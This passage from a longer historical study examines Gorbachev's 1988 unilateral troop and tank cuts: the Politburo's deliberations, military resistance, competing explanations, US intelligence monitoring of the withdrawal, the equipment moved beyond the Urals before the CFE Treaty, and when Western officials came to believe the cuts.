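Gorbachev ranked perestroika above the effect on world opinion. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, added "very tensely" that the next five-year plan would fail without lower military spending. In Chernyaev's account, Gorbachev made clear only near the end that he meant unilateral reductions, separate from anything Moscow was preparing for the negotiations. The Defense Council, which oversaw military policy, made its decision on 9 November, nine days after the meeting with the advisers.

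### What Gorbachev hid

Gorbachev limited what his colleagues knew about the cuts, but the common claim that he kept the numbers from the Politburo is too strong. The National Security Archive writes that the Politburo never discussed the full scope of the cuts, and Chernyaev's notes from 3 November contain no figure for them. But in the minutes of the Politburo session of 27–28 December, which the Archive also published, Gorbachev recalls that the Defense Council and the Politburo had discussed the figure of 500,000. Dmitry Yazov, the defence minister, also said that both bodies had considered the proposals before the speech. Gorbachev seems to have asked for agreement in principle first and supplied the main figure later. It is less clear how much the Politburo knew about the tanks and the regional split.

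The figure Gorbachev announced was also too low. At the December session, he explained that the real cut was 600,000, because the leadership had added 100,000 construction troops to settle a dispute about drafting students. Shevardnadze wanted to announce the higher number. Gorbachev refused because, when the two sides compared their armies, Moscow insisted that construction troops were not real soldiers, so it could hardly take credit for cutting them. The deception made his concession look smaller than it was.

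On 3 November Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union spent over twice as much as the United States on its military, and that if this came out "all our new thinking and our new foreign policy will go to hell". He may have meant spending relative to the size of the economy, since in December he talked about defence's share of national revenue. Knight (2026), in *Beyond pleasant lunches*, puts defence spending at 15–25% of Soviet GDP. Gorbachev feared that people who learned the true figure would call his proposal "rubbish" and tell him to cut spending to a third or a quarter. He also said that if the leadership admitted it could not plan the economy without unilateral cuts, it would have to explain why, and "today we cannot tell even the party about it".

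So the Soviet Union was open about the tanks, which NATO could count, but not about the pressure behind the decision. Its secret spending figures were evidence that it might be in the situation described in the second Bayes example, where even a greedy leadership might well have made cuts to save money.

The secrecy is much weaker evidence that Gorbachev had hostile aims, because a sincere leader would also have had reason to hide how badly he needed the cuts. In December he described an argument, which he had seen in the American press and in advice to the incoming Bush administration, that Moscow was retreating because it had no choice, so Washington could offer nothing and wait for further concessions. Gorbachev conceded "some grain of realism" in this, but he worried that it would keep the West from responding. He also seems to have meant to publish the figures eventually. In October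 he had suggested cutting for two years and then announcing how much the Soviet Union had started with and how much was left.

Sceptics could suspect that economic and social pressure had prompted the cuts without seeing secret figures. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, written just after the speech, argued that a shrinking pool of recruits was already making it hard for Moscow to keep such a large force. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat units or construction brigades.

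### Resistance in the armed forces

Some senior officers wanted a buildup instead. In May 1988 Marshal Viktor Kulikov, who commanded the Warsaw Pact's forces, told the Pact's leaders that the danger of war in Europe was growing and that they needed more stockpiles, airstrips and airborne troops. Georgy Shakhnazarov, one of Gorbachev's closest aides, attacked this view in a sarcastic memorandum, *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov's Report* (1988). Gorbachev had told the Politburo a year earlier to stop trying to match NATO and settle for "sufficient" forces.

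Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev's position, as chief of the General Staff, is less clear. He led the small group that wrote the 1986 Soviet plan to abolish nuclear weapons, so he did not oppose disarmament as such. But Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the plan would have removed American nuclear missiles from Europe while preserving the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. In their view, Gorbachev later went much further on conventional cuts than Akhromeyev had intended. Akhromeyev left his post in December 1988, just as Gorbachev announced the cuts, and many people in the West took this as a protest. But he stayed on as Gorbachev's military adviser, so his departure is weak evidence of a break between them.

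Chernyaev expected trouble from the officers. In a memorandum of 10 November, published by the National Security Archive, he reminded Gorbachev of the problems that followed when the army retired large numbers of officers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He suggested promoting departing officers early to give them better pensions. He also wanted to spend 25–30% of the money saved on the armed forces' social problems, including housing. He advised presenting the decision to the outside world as the result of a report by the Defence Ministry and the General Staff, to prevent talk of a split between army and party.

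Chernyaev's last piece of advice might have made the signal less convincing. If American policymakers looked for leaders who took political risks, as Bowen concluded, then Chernyaev was proposing to hide some evidence of those risks.

The argument at the December Politburo session was about how to carry out the cuts, for which the Foreign and Defence Ministries had proposed different terms. Shevardnadze described the differences, so the military's position in this table is partly his version.

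| Question | Foreign Ministry | Defence Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| What should the remaining forces in Eastern Europe look like? | They should have a clearly defensive structure, as Gorbachev had promised | They should become "more defensive" |
| Who should see the withdrawal schedule? | The allies should agree to it and the public should see it | The ministry should handle it in the usual course of business |
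| How open should the process be? | As open as possible | "Acceptably" open, and only about withdrawals from allied countries |
| What should the Soviet parliament receive? | Specific military plans | The main lines only |

Shevardnadze warned that the West would seize on any difference between the speech and what Moscow did. Yazov replied that the Americans kept secrets too. He planned to remove tank regiments from the divisions staying in Germany but keep their motorised infantry, and saw no reason to reveal the whole structure for the sake of openness. He also assured the Politburo that the armed forces had accepted the cuts "with understanding". The National Security Archive finds no real opposition to Gorbachev's course in the minutes, and Yazov was already planning the withdrawal. But the generals were trying to keep control of the details by which NATO would judge whether Moscow had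 kept its word.

Gorbachev never fully followed Chernyaev's advice about the officers, and some of them had to move into temporary housing. The National Security Archive connects their frustration to the attempted coup of August 1991, in which Yazov took part. The link is plausible, but the 1988 cuts were probably one grievance among many. By the time of the coup, the Soviet Union had lost its allies in Eastern Europe, accepted a united Germany in NATO and begun bringing home far more troops than Gorbachev had promised in 1988. The plotters were also trying to stop a new treaty that would have given the Soviet republics more power.

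The coup is also weak evidence of how costly the signal was when Gorbachev sent it. The models use the cost a leader expects when deciding, and Chernyaev's memorandum is about unhappy officers, not a coup. The officers would also have been just as angry with a greedy leader who sent them home.

### The case for economic necessity

Political scientists disagree about whether economic decline forced Gorbachev to act or new ideas changed what he wanted. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) argue that other scholars had underestimated the economic pressure on Moscow, and that this pressure produced many of the new ideas.

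In their account, the Soviet growth rate fell steadily from 1960 and then sharply in the mid-1970s, halving between 1975 and 1980. In the ten years before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one. Between 1893 and 1913, Britain lagged Germany by only 0.8 points a year, which was enough to alarm British politicians and change the country's foreign policy. The Soviet Union was also much weaker to begin with. Its economy never exceeded 57% of the size of the American one, even by CIA estimates, which many economists consider too generous.

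Brooks and Wohlforth also propose a test of how much the new ideas mattered. Soviet hard-liners faced the same economic pressure as Gorbachev but had little sympathy for the new ideas, so if they also wanted to retreat, the ideas were probably less important. The December minutes provide some evidence that they did. Yegor Ligachev, a leading conservative, told the Politburo that "we need disarmament most of all" because the military budget made it so hard to fix the economy. Gorbachev's complaints also suggest that economic pressure mattered. According to *A Meeting of the Politburo* (1988), he told his colleagues in March that foreign assistance took 41 billion rubles a year from the budget, and that Cuba took 27 billion.

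But Brooks and Wohlforth try to explain why the Soviet Union pulled back from its global rivalry at all, a broader question than why it withdrew these particular tanks. Necessity explains the December cuts only if a hostile leadership with the same budget would have given up the same forces without waiting for a treaty, which seems doubtful. To save money, such a leadership could have discharged soldiers stationed in the Soviet interior and kept the tanks in Germany to trade for Western cuts. It could also have followed Arbatov's advice and scrapped old equipment.

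It is also unclear how much the economy forced Gorbachev to do. When he and Ryzhkov called the cuts necessary, they meant necessary for perestroika and a better standard of living, goals they had chosen. A different leadership could have kept funding the army at consumers' expense for longer. Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, quotes the historian David Shumaker's observation that earlier Soviet leaders had responded to similar pressures in fundamentally different ways.

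### The case for new ideas

Robert English's *Russia and the Idea of the West* and Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* give ideas a larger role. English stresses a change in how part of the Soviet elite saw their country's place in the world, while Evangelista stresses contacts between Soviet specialists and Western scientists and arms-control experts. Anyone applying this explanation to the 1988 cuts would have to show that the ideas did not simply follow from economic decline, that they reached the people who decided, and that the cuts would have been different without those ideas.

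Soviet leaders had changed how they talked about the arms race. Chernyaev's *Notes from a Meeting of the Politburo* (1988) records a meeting on 20 June at which Andrei Gromyko, foreign minister for most of the Cold War, blamed the political leadership for building ever more nuclear weapons in the mistaken belief that the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war. Gorbachev mocked the idea of matching all of NATO "cannon by cannon, plane by plane" and said that the country might as well bring in ration cards and become a military camp. These remarks were about both cost and whether the weapons had ever made the country safer.

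Some evidence also suggests Western influence. Earlier in 1988 Gorbachev told the Politburo to "prepare the cards" on conventional forces, and according to the National Security Archive he meant to take account of proposals from American senators and European social democrats. *Joint US-Soviet Seminar on Conventional Arms Reductions in Europe* (Conetta, 1989) describes a Moscow conference that September where Soviet and American specialists discussed conventional reductions. Knight adds that both sides often brought up unilateral steps and defensive restructuring.

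Knight also tries to trace the influence of the West German defence analyst Lutz Unterseher. Unterseher designed forces that could defend territory but not easily invade, and he thought governments should use unilateral cuts to get disarmament started. In January 1987 a Soviet embassy official took him to lunch in Bonn and asked for his unpublished papers. Andrei Kokoshin, Arbatov's deputy, followed this Western debate closely. Evangelista, who interviewed Kokoshin in 1990, wrote that Unterseher's work had particularly influenced him. Arbatov could have passed the ideas on to Gorbachev.

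Knight, who later worked with Unterseher and became his friend, found no clear evidence that Kokoshin had briefed Gorbachev, and suggests only that Arbatov probably did. Arbatov's June memorandum shows that Gorbachev had received advice about tanks and pontoon bridges five months before he raised them in the Politburo. But Arbatov explained the choice of those forces by citing NATO's complaints about Soviet strategy, which he could have learned about without reading Unterseher.

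The timing is another difficulty. Knight quotes the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen, who notes that even civilian Soviet experts were quite hostile to Western ideas about defensive forces until after Gorbachev came to power. Knight thinks Gorbachev had already decided to cut spending and saw these ideas as a good way to do it. If so, Western experts may have affected which forces he cut more than whether he cut at all.

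Forsberg's comparison of Germany and Japan is a problem for any explanation based on need alone. In 1990 Gorbachev accepted German unification within NATO but refused to return the Kurile Islands to Japan, even though Japan was about as powerful as Germany and the islands mattered less to Moscow than Germany did. Forsberg attributes this difference to the trust that had grown between the Soviet and German leaders. The comparison suggests that Gorbachev had some choice about where to make concessions, though it does not cover the 1988 cuts.

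### What each motive implies for the signal

Economic need probably explains much of the size of the cuts, while concern about how Soviet forces looked to the West helps explain which forces were cut. The choice of tanks and bridging units is therefore better evidence of Soviet aims than the total of 500,000 troops. Gorbachev told the Politburo that these units made the defensive doctrine impossible to believe. The remark is useful evidence because he made it in private to colleagues who did not need reassurance about Soviet intentions. He did need their agreement, though, and he also promised them that the country would stay powerful through better technology.

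Even if new ideas drove the cuts, they may not have changed what the Soviet leadership wanted. Brooks and Wohlforth distinguish between theories in which ideas change a government's beliefs about what works and theories in which ideas change its aims. A greedy leadership could conclude that massed tanks were a poor investment and remain greedy. Only a change in aims would make the Soviet Union a security-seeking state in the sense of the trust game.

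Some Soviet planners had doubted the value of the tanks for years. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 which found that an army planning to advance 150 kilometres a day could not manage even 50 on a nuclear battlefield, and that most of its soldiers would die of radiation. Other planners worried that NATO's air power cancelled out much of the Soviet advantage on the ground. The more a greedy leadership shared these doubts, the less it would have given up by withdrawing the tanks.

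The two motives also differ in how long they were likely to last. Any successor to Gorbachev would have inherited the same weak economy but might not have shared his new ideas. NATO therefore had more reason to expect a cut to outlast Gorbachev if it was made out of economic need, at least until the economy recovered.

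## Monitoring reports: what was withdrawn and what could be reversed

Gorbachev had given himself two years to make the cuts. By the autumn of 1989 enough units had left for American analysts to compare his promises with what the Soviet army was doing. The National Intelligence Council made this comparison in its October memorandum, using information up to 1 September. The CIA's *U.S. Intelligence on the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, 1989-1991*, a collection of declassified assessments, reprints the memorandum's tables.

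### The count in September 1989

| Area | Item | Promised cut | American estimate | Share completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | Divisions | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Eastern Europe | Tanks | 5,300 | 2,700–2,800 | 51–53% |
| Eastern Europe | Combat aircraft | 260–321 | 180 | 56–69% |
| Eastern Europe | Air-assault units | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Eastern Europe | River-crossing units | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Atlantic to the Urals | Tanks | 10,000 | 1,600 | 16% |
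| Atlantic to the Urals | Artillery | 8,500 | 1,400 | 16% |
| Atlantic to the Urals | Combat aircraft | 800 | 530 | 66% |

With 16 months to go, the Soviet Union had made about half the cuts it promised in Eastern Europe but had barely started cutting tanks and artillery across the wider zone.

The two tank figures can be consistent even though Eastern Europe lies inside the zone, because the analysts apparently did not count the tanks withdrawn from there as reductions. They had found most of those tanks at units and bases in the Soviet Union. The 1,600 were other tanks, mostly old T-10s, T-54s and T-55s from divisions that were closing down in the western Soviet Union.

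Soviet claims and American counts did not always match. Soviet spokesmen said 120 to 162 aircraft had been withdrawn, but American analysts counted 180. The spokesmen also claimed about 700 artillery pieces, a figure that probably included withdrawals from Mongolia. The analysts could identify only 36 that seemed to have left Eastern Europe, all of them rocket launchers on railway wagons in East Germany. They had no count of their own for soldiers, only a Soviet figure of 31,800.

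### What Soviet officials said about the tanks

Gorbachev had left open what would happen to the tanks. Soviet officials gave several answers over the next five months, and the National Intelligence Council listed them by date.

| Date | Speaker | What he said |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 1988 | Major General Lebedev, General Staff | Whole units would leave with their equipment and disband, and much of the equipment, including the latest tanks, would go for scrap |
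| 16 January 1989 | Marshal Akhromeyev | The army would destroy all 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe |
| 18 January | Gorbachev | Of the full 10,000 tanks, half would go for destruction and half to civilian use |
| 24 January | Karpov, deputy foreign minister | Half would go for scrap and half to civilian or training use |
| 17 April | General Snetkov, commander in East Germany | Tanks from East Germany would go beyond the Urals, some into storage and some to civilian use |
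| 5 May | Lieutenant General Fursin, chief of staff in East Germany | A thousand tanks were already beyond the Urals and would become bulldozers |
| 12 May | Colonel General Chervov, General Staff | The army would destroy 5,000 tanks and use 5,000 for towing or target practice |
| 19 May | General Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff | Moscow reserved the option of keeping equipment from Eastern Europe |

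In July, Defence Minister Yazov confirmed that some of the withdrawn tanks were going to units in the Soviet Union and others into storage. He said the tanks the army was destroying were old ones from the 1950s and 1960s.

The American analysts had reached much the same conclusion by September. They found that the Soviet army was not destroying the tanks it withdrew from Eastern Europe. Most of these were T-64s, an older but still capable model. They were replacing T-10s, T-54s, T-55s and the oldest T-64s at home, some of which had sat in depots for years. The analysts expected nearly all the destroyed tanks to come from this old stock. The Soviet units staying in East Germany would have only the more modern T-80s.

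This made the sacrifice smaller than Akhromeyev and Lebedev had suggested. A greedy leadership would have found it easier to give up worn-out tanks in Soviet depots than good ones, and Arbatov had recommended a gesture of that kind in June 1988. But the army was moving half its tanks in Eastern Europe back across Poland or Czechoslovakia, which Arbatov's plan would not have required.

The analysts thought the political leadership had imposed the withdrawal and left the General Staff to organise the remaining forces, and that the generals had adjusted the plan as they went. They did not think Gorbachev had set out to deceive the West. Most of what the army was doing made military sense to them and was roughly what they would have expected if Soviet officials had not made so many extra promises.

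### How the remaining divisions changed

Lebedev had said that whole units would leave, but the six tank divisions did not leave intact. Two of the first three, the 25th Tank Division and the 32nd Guards Tank Division, came from East Germany. All their tanks left, but each division handed its motorised infantry regiment to a division that was staying, and a tank regiment went home in its place. Most of their artillery probably stayed too.

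The generals used this equipment to rebuild the other divisions. The National Intelligence Council's April 1990 memorandum, *The Direction of Change in the Warsaw Pact*, gives the old and new structures.

| | Tank division: old | Tank division: new | Motorised rifle division: old | Motorised rifle division: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank regiments | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Motorised infantry regiments | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
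| Tanks | 319 or 363 | 250 | 260 or 277 | 155 |
| Armoured troop carriers | 251 | 340–432 | 455 | 655 |

Artillery battalions grew from 18 guns to 24, and tank divisions gained a battalion. These increases did not break the promises Gorbachev had made in New York, where he had set no figure for artillery in Eastern Europe. But he had also promised an "unambiguously defensive" structure, and guns are as useful to an attacker as to a defender. The October memorandum criticised Soviet officials for not being entirely forthright about the extra guns, or about the roughly 2,000 additional troop carriers that the new structure might need.

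### Why analysts still thought the withdrawal was real

Despite all this, the National Intelligence Council judged that the withdrawal was genuine and that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe would lose a great deal of offensive power. They would shrink from 30 divisions with 120 manoeuvre regiments (the tank and infantry regiments that do most of the fighting) to 24 divisions with 96. The number of T-72s and T-80s, the best tanks, had not risen to make up for the missing T-64s.

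The drop from 120 regiments to 96 understates the change, because many of those that stayed were switching from tanks to infantry. In November 1989 another memorandum in the CIA collection projected that seven tank divisions and eight motorised rifle divisions would remain in East Germany at the end of 1990. Restructuring these divisions and withdrawing four other tank divisions would cut the number of tank regiments from 41 to 14. Each infantry regiment kept a tank battalion, but the memorandum judged that commanders would find it harder to mass tanks for a breakthrough.

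The reinforcements were also arriving slowly. The army needed to bring in about 1,800 troop carriers, 400 artillery pieces and 200 anti-tank guns to complete the new structure in East Germany. By late November it had brought in about 450 carriers, 100 artillery pieces and 100 anti-tank guns. The divisions would probably stay at around 85% of full strength, because there were too few soldiers to raise their readiness.

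In September 1989 the US intelligence agencies estimated how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare different kinds of attack. The National Intelligence Council reprinted the estimates in April 1990 and added that political changes since September would probably lengthen those times. The estimates account for cuts by Moscow's allies, who had announced reductions of 81,300 soldiers and 2,751 tanks of their own.

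| Attack | Days to prepare before the cuts | Days to prepare after the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Three army groups, with training first | 14–21 | 35–45 |
| Four army groups in the lead, with training first | 28–35 | 40–50 |
| Three army groups, without training | 7–14 | 9–16 |
| Four army groups in the lead, without training | 14–21 | 18–25 |

The cuts most affected the smaller attack, which would have depended on forces already near the border. They did much less to delay an attack by reservists who had not trained after their call-up. The analysts thought Soviet commanders would see such an attack as very risky, but did not rule it out.

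By September 1989 the air cuts were the closest to completion, but they did the least for NATO. The analysts estimated that the cuts left the Soviet ability to mount an air offensive almost unchanged. About half the light bombers withdrawn from Eastern Europe had only moved to the western Soviet Union and could return quickly. The share of a promised cut that a state has completed is therefore a poor measure of how much safer its rival has become.

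The November memorandum concluded that the cuts would virtually eliminate the Soviet Union's already limited ability to launch a ground attack at short notice. Given enough time to mobilise, however, the General Staff would still have been fairly confident in a deep offensive against NATO in central Europe.

### How the West could watch

No treaty required Moscow to let anyone check the cuts. Western governments had to combine what they observed with what the Soviet army chose to show them. The CIA withheld parts of some assessments to protect its sources, so historians can't always tell how analysts arrived at a particular figure.

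Satellites could photograph the whole Soviet Union, including places closed to foreigners. In East Germany, Western officers could also watch from the road. Under a 1947 agreement, American and Soviet commanders kept small liaison missions in each other's zones, and Britain and France had similar arrangements. According to the U.S. Army's *US Military Liaison Mission Ends October 3 1990*, the American mission had at most fourteen accredited members at a time, supported by about 50 drivers, analysts and equipment specialists. The members carried Soviet passes and gathered intelligence openly. Brewer Thompson, of the US National Archives, writes that they could generally go where they liked outside restricted areas.

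The missions could see tanks leave East Germany but could not follow them into the Soviet Union, so the October memorandum's findings about departures are much firmer than those about what happened next. Analysts could not account for most of the 1,600 old tanks removed from units in the western Soviet Union, and they had not confirmed that any aircraft had been scrapped.

The Soviet army invited the press to watch its withdrawal from Hungary. The first 31 tanks left on 25 April 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *54 Soviet Tanks, 600 Troops Pulled Out of Hungary* describes a later departure with a parade, an army band and a Soviet soldier singing a patriotic song in Hungarian. Those 54 tanks were about 1% of the number due to leave Eastern Europe. In Corvinak's *Russians Go Home* (2021), a reporter who went to an early press event remembers seeing one tank and meeting two of its crew, who would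 not give their names and, when asked where they came from, said the Soviet Union.

These events were more useful when officers named the units in advance. The Deseret News' *Soviets Ready to Begin Pullout From Hungary* reported that, before the first departure, the Soviet commander in Hungary told journalists the 13th Tank Division would leave from Kiskunhalas. American analysts could then look for that division. By September they judged that most and perhaps all of it had left its garrisons, and they had found its tanks at bases in the Soviet Union.

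Members of the House Armed Services Committee visited Soviet units in August 1989 and praised their hosts for unprecedented access. However, according to Stars and Stripes' *Lawmakers confused by Soviet visit say East bloc pullout hard to assess* (1989), Representative John Kasich told reporters that they did not know how much combat power was left after the restructuring. The committee's chairman, Les Aspin, explained that the Soviet army was detaching regiments from the departing divisions and attaching them to divisions that would stay. He accepted that Moscow had no duty to explain a unilateral cut, but urged it to make its actions as clear as possible.

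Visitors could confirm that tanks were leaving, but not how strong the rest of the army would be. The Soviet army could have helped them judge this by publishing its plans for the remaining divisions. Shevardnadze had wanted it to do so, but Yazov had resisted in the Politburo.

### Three kinds of reversibility

How easily Moscow could have undone the cuts depends on whether one means the equipment, the forward position or the political setting.

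The equipment was the easiest to recover. In 1989 the Soviet Union was keeping the T-64s it withdrew from Eastern Europe, so it could have put them back into service with only crews, fuel and repairs. If it had scrapped them, it would have had to build new tanks.

Recovering the forward position would have taken longer. Trains would have had to carry thousands of tanks west again, and Western governments would have had a good chance of noticing. But in the autumn of 1989 no treaty prevented it, and the Soviet army still had bases and 27 divisions in Eastern Europe. As the October memorandum noted, Moscow was free to adjust the withdrawal as it went. The analysts doubted that Moscow would cheat mainly because Gorbachev wanted a treaty, and they thought he would not endanger it for a short-term advantage that the West would almost certainly discover.

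Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the last months of 1989, and their successors wanted the Soviet army out. By April 1990 Moscow had agreed to remove all its forces from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by the middle of 1991. This raised the number of divisions leaving Eastern Europe from six to at least 11. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Union Agrees to Withdraw Troops From Hungary by Mid-'91* reported that talks with Hungary had briefly broken down because Soviet negotiators wanted two more months. Under the final terms, Hungary would get back the land and buildings the army had used. The last Soviet general left Hungary in June 1991.

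This made a return far harder than the unilateral cuts had. Allied armies had supplied nearly half of the Pact's first wave in central Europe, and Soviet reinforcements depended on the allies' railways and police. The National Intelligence Council now told American officials that Moscow could not rely on the allied forces and had to doubt whether it could bring reinforcements through their countries. It judged that these events had a greater effect than Gorbachev's announced withdrawal, and that the Pact was no longer a significant offensive threat.

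The withdrawal from Eastern Europe had barely progressed since September. On 1 January 1990, halfway through the two years, analysts still estimated that the army had removed 2,600 to 2,775 tanks from the region. Across the wider zone, it had cut 3,260 tanks, 2,120 artillery pieces and 580 aircraft, or about 33%, 25% and 73% of what Gorbachev had promised. The analysts expected the army to finish the cuts on time.

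The cuts became hard to reverse mainly because of events Gorbachev had not planned. Benjamin Fischer, who edited the CIA collection, writes that Gorbachev did not expect the Soviet Union's allies to reject communism. If so, their rejection of it can't show how much he meant to give up in December 1988, though his decision not to stop them by force is evidence about his aims a year later.

### The CFE Treaty and the equipment beyond the Urals

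The CFE Treaty, which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each alliance had to destroy or convert the rest within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force, and had to let inspectors watch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, a chapter from an official history of the US agency that carried out inspections, describes the required reductions as "complete, irreversible, and verifiable".

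In April 1990 the National Intelligence Council had judged that, under such limits, the Soviet Union could not mount a full-scale offensive even after calling up all its reserves in the zone. But the Council assumed that the Soviet Union would destroy its surplus weapons. Before the signing, the Soviet army moved more than 57,000 pieces of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty required neither destruction nor inspection. This was legal because no state had yet signed, but NATO governments worried that the Soviet Union could quickly bring the weapons back.

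The data that the signatories exchanged on 18 November showed the scale of the move. The Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the zone, down from 41,580 in July 1988 by its own figures. That was about twice the cut of 10,000 that Gorbachev had promised. However, another chapter of the same history, also on the Federation of American Scientists website, records a Soviet statement that the army had destroyed, exported or converted only a little over 4,000 tanks since 1989. Gorbachev had said in January 1989 that all 10,000 would be destroyed or converted to civilian use. With six weeks left, the army had disposed of fewer than half that number, even counting exports.

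Soviet diplomats said another 8,000 tanks had gone to units in Asia or depots beyond the Urals, which still left almost 9,000 tanks in the decline unexplained. The Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, a critical commentary published just before the signing, put the number moved east at 15,000 or more. The higher figure would account for most of the unexplained tanks.

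American officials at first told President Bush that the Soviet data might be wrong by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991 US intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Shevardnadze had sent US Secretary of State James Baker detailed figures for the transfers five weeks before the signing, so the Soviet Union was fairly open about how much equipment it had moved. However, a Soviet negotiator had led other diplomats to expect about 1,600 sites open to inspection, and the final number was below 1,000.

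The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a congressional report, attributes the transfers beyond the Urals to the unilateral cuts, the agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying its weapons. The unilateral cuts had sent tanks there from the start, as Snetkov and Fursin said in the spring of 1989. The transfers could serve both a leader who wanted to reassure the West and generals who wanted to keep their tanks.

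The generals then reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry, gave other weapons to new coastal defence units, and claimed that the treaty did not cover them. This was much harder to defend than their previous move. When James Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, went to Moscow in December 1990, Yazov refused to reconsider. Woolsey told him that the United States would accept this only "over my dead body". Bush held the treaty back from the Senate until the two governments settled the dispute in June 1991.

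Under the settlement, the reassigned weapons counted towards the Soviet limits. Moscow also pledged to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces of equipment beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, including 6,000 tanks. This was about a quarter of the amount it had moved. NATO would have no inspectors there, so the army was to leave the wreckage where satellites could see it.

Russia inherited the pledge and missed the deadline. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general told the other signatories that the work cost too much and that the weapons were no threat because weather and neglect had already ruined them. He had an obvious reason to say so, but tanks do deteriorate without maintenance, and equipment that Moscow could have recovered in 1990 may have been beyond repair by 1995. In 1996 Russia accepted a new deadline of 2000 and promised to display the tanks left outdoors with their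 hatches and engine covers open, and to let foreign experts examine them before it scrapped them.

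## Western government records: who believed the cuts, and when

Western leaders had to respond to the cuts long before anyone knew what would happen to the tanks. In the winter of 1988–89 they were setting defence budgets, deciding whether to build new nuclear missiles for Europe and preparing for talks on conventional forces. Their choices on each depended on what they thought Gorbachev was doing.

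Someone who "believed the cuts" might have believed any of four things:

- The offer was sincere, meaning that Gorbachev intended to make the cuts.
- The Soviet army was carrying them out.
- Soviet aims had changed, so that Moscow no longer wanted to gain at the West's expense.
- The change would outlast Gorbachev.

These beliefs did not have to go together. A sceptic could accept that Gorbachev would withdraw every tank he had promised and still think the withdrawal was meant to rebuild Soviet power. The records give rough dates for each belief.

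| Belief | Who held it, and when | Months after the speech |
|---|---|---|
| The offer was sincere | Most US intelligence analysts by February or March 1989; President Bush by December 1989 | 2–3; 12 |
| The army was carrying out the cuts | US intelligence, in October 1989 | 10 |
| Soviet aims had changed | US analysts disagreed in April 1989; the Bush administration mostly accepted it by December; NATO's leaders acted on it in July 1990 | 12; 19 |
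| The change would outlast Gorbachev | No firm date: US analysts thought a complete reversal unlikely in April 1989 but never agreed about the long term | – |

### What analysts expected in November 1988

About three weeks before the speech, US intelligence agencies completed an estimate of how Moscow would approach the coming talks on conventional forces. The CIA collection reprints its main judgements. The analysts thought Soviet leaders would rather trade cuts with NATO than make them alone, because a trade would keep the two sides' forces in balance. NATO's proposal would have required the Warsaw Pact to withdraw or destroy about 25,000 tanks, while NATO gave up about 900, and the analysts were sure the Pact would reject it. They warned that an agreement Moscow could accept might take years or prove impossible.

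The analysts were better at anticipating unilateral cuts than at predicting their size. They thought Moscow could gain a good deal in Western Europe by withdrawing some forces unilaterally, especially from Hungary. But they also warned that Soviet leaders might present a reorganisation of the army as a cut, when its real purpose was to prepare units for a long conventional war. The warning was reasonable, since the generals did use the withdrawal to rebuild the divisions that stayed. It also gave sceptics an explanation for a cut before Gorbachev announced one.

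Douglas MacEachin, who led the CIA's analysis of the Soviet Union, was testifying to the Senate Intelligence Committee in closed session while Gorbachev spoke. According to the National Security Archive, he had predicted that Gorbachev would have to shift resources away from the military, and he told the senators they might learn in 15 minutes whether he was right. But he dismissed a story about very large cuts as "totally unfounded". Then a news bulletin reported a cut of 500,000 troops. MacEachin admitted that if his analysts had forecast such a cut a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy". They had struggled to get others to consider even a unilateral cut of 50,000 to 60,000.

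He also said that the CIA had never really studied whether the Soviet political system might transform itself, and that he would not have published such a study if one had existed. His remarks suggest that before the speech, many officials thought the Soviet Union was very unlikely to be security-seeking. In the earlier Bayes' rule example, the cut raised the probability from 0.2 to 0.6. For an official who started at 0.02, the same cut would have raised it only to 0.11.

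### Leaders who already trusted Gorbachev

Some Western leaders had changed their minds about Gorbachev before December 1988. In Moscow that May, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era". But Vice-President George Bush told a reporter soon afterwards that the Cold War wasn't over, according to *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* (The National Interest, 2014). Wohlforth writes in *Cold War Endgame* (2002) that Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, left office sure that they had transformed relations with Moscow.

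Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, had decided in 1984 that the West could do business with Gorbachev, and in November 1988 she said that the Cold War was over. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, had urged the West in February 1987 to take Gorbachev at his word. Chancellor Helmut Kohl took longer. In 1986 he had compared Gorbachev's skill at public relations to that of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister. But he visited Moscow in October 1988, and in January 1989 he told Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest allies, that Bush was in a delicate position with Congress.

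Reagan, Shultz, Thatcher and Genscher trusted Gorbachev before he announced the 1988 cuts, so the cuts can't explain their trust. Their evidence included the INF Treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, which was already under way.

Thatcher and Genscher both trusted Gorbachev but favoured different policies. Thatcher wanted NATO to replace its ageing Lance missiles, short-range nuclear weapons based mainly in West Germany, while Genscher wanted early talks on reducing such weapons. In their November estimate, US analysts expected West Germany to be the ally most responsive to Soviet initiatives and Britain to be the second most resistant, after France.

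### A quiet lunch and a loud public reaction

After the speech, Gorbachev had lunch with Reagan and Bush on Governors Island in New York harbour. According to the American record, published by the National Security Archive, Reagan said he had received a brief report on the speech and "it all sounded good to him". Bush, who had won the presidential election a month earlier, said he had seen the speech on television and that every seat seemed to be full. He said he wanted to build on what Reagan had done but would need "a little time to review the issues".

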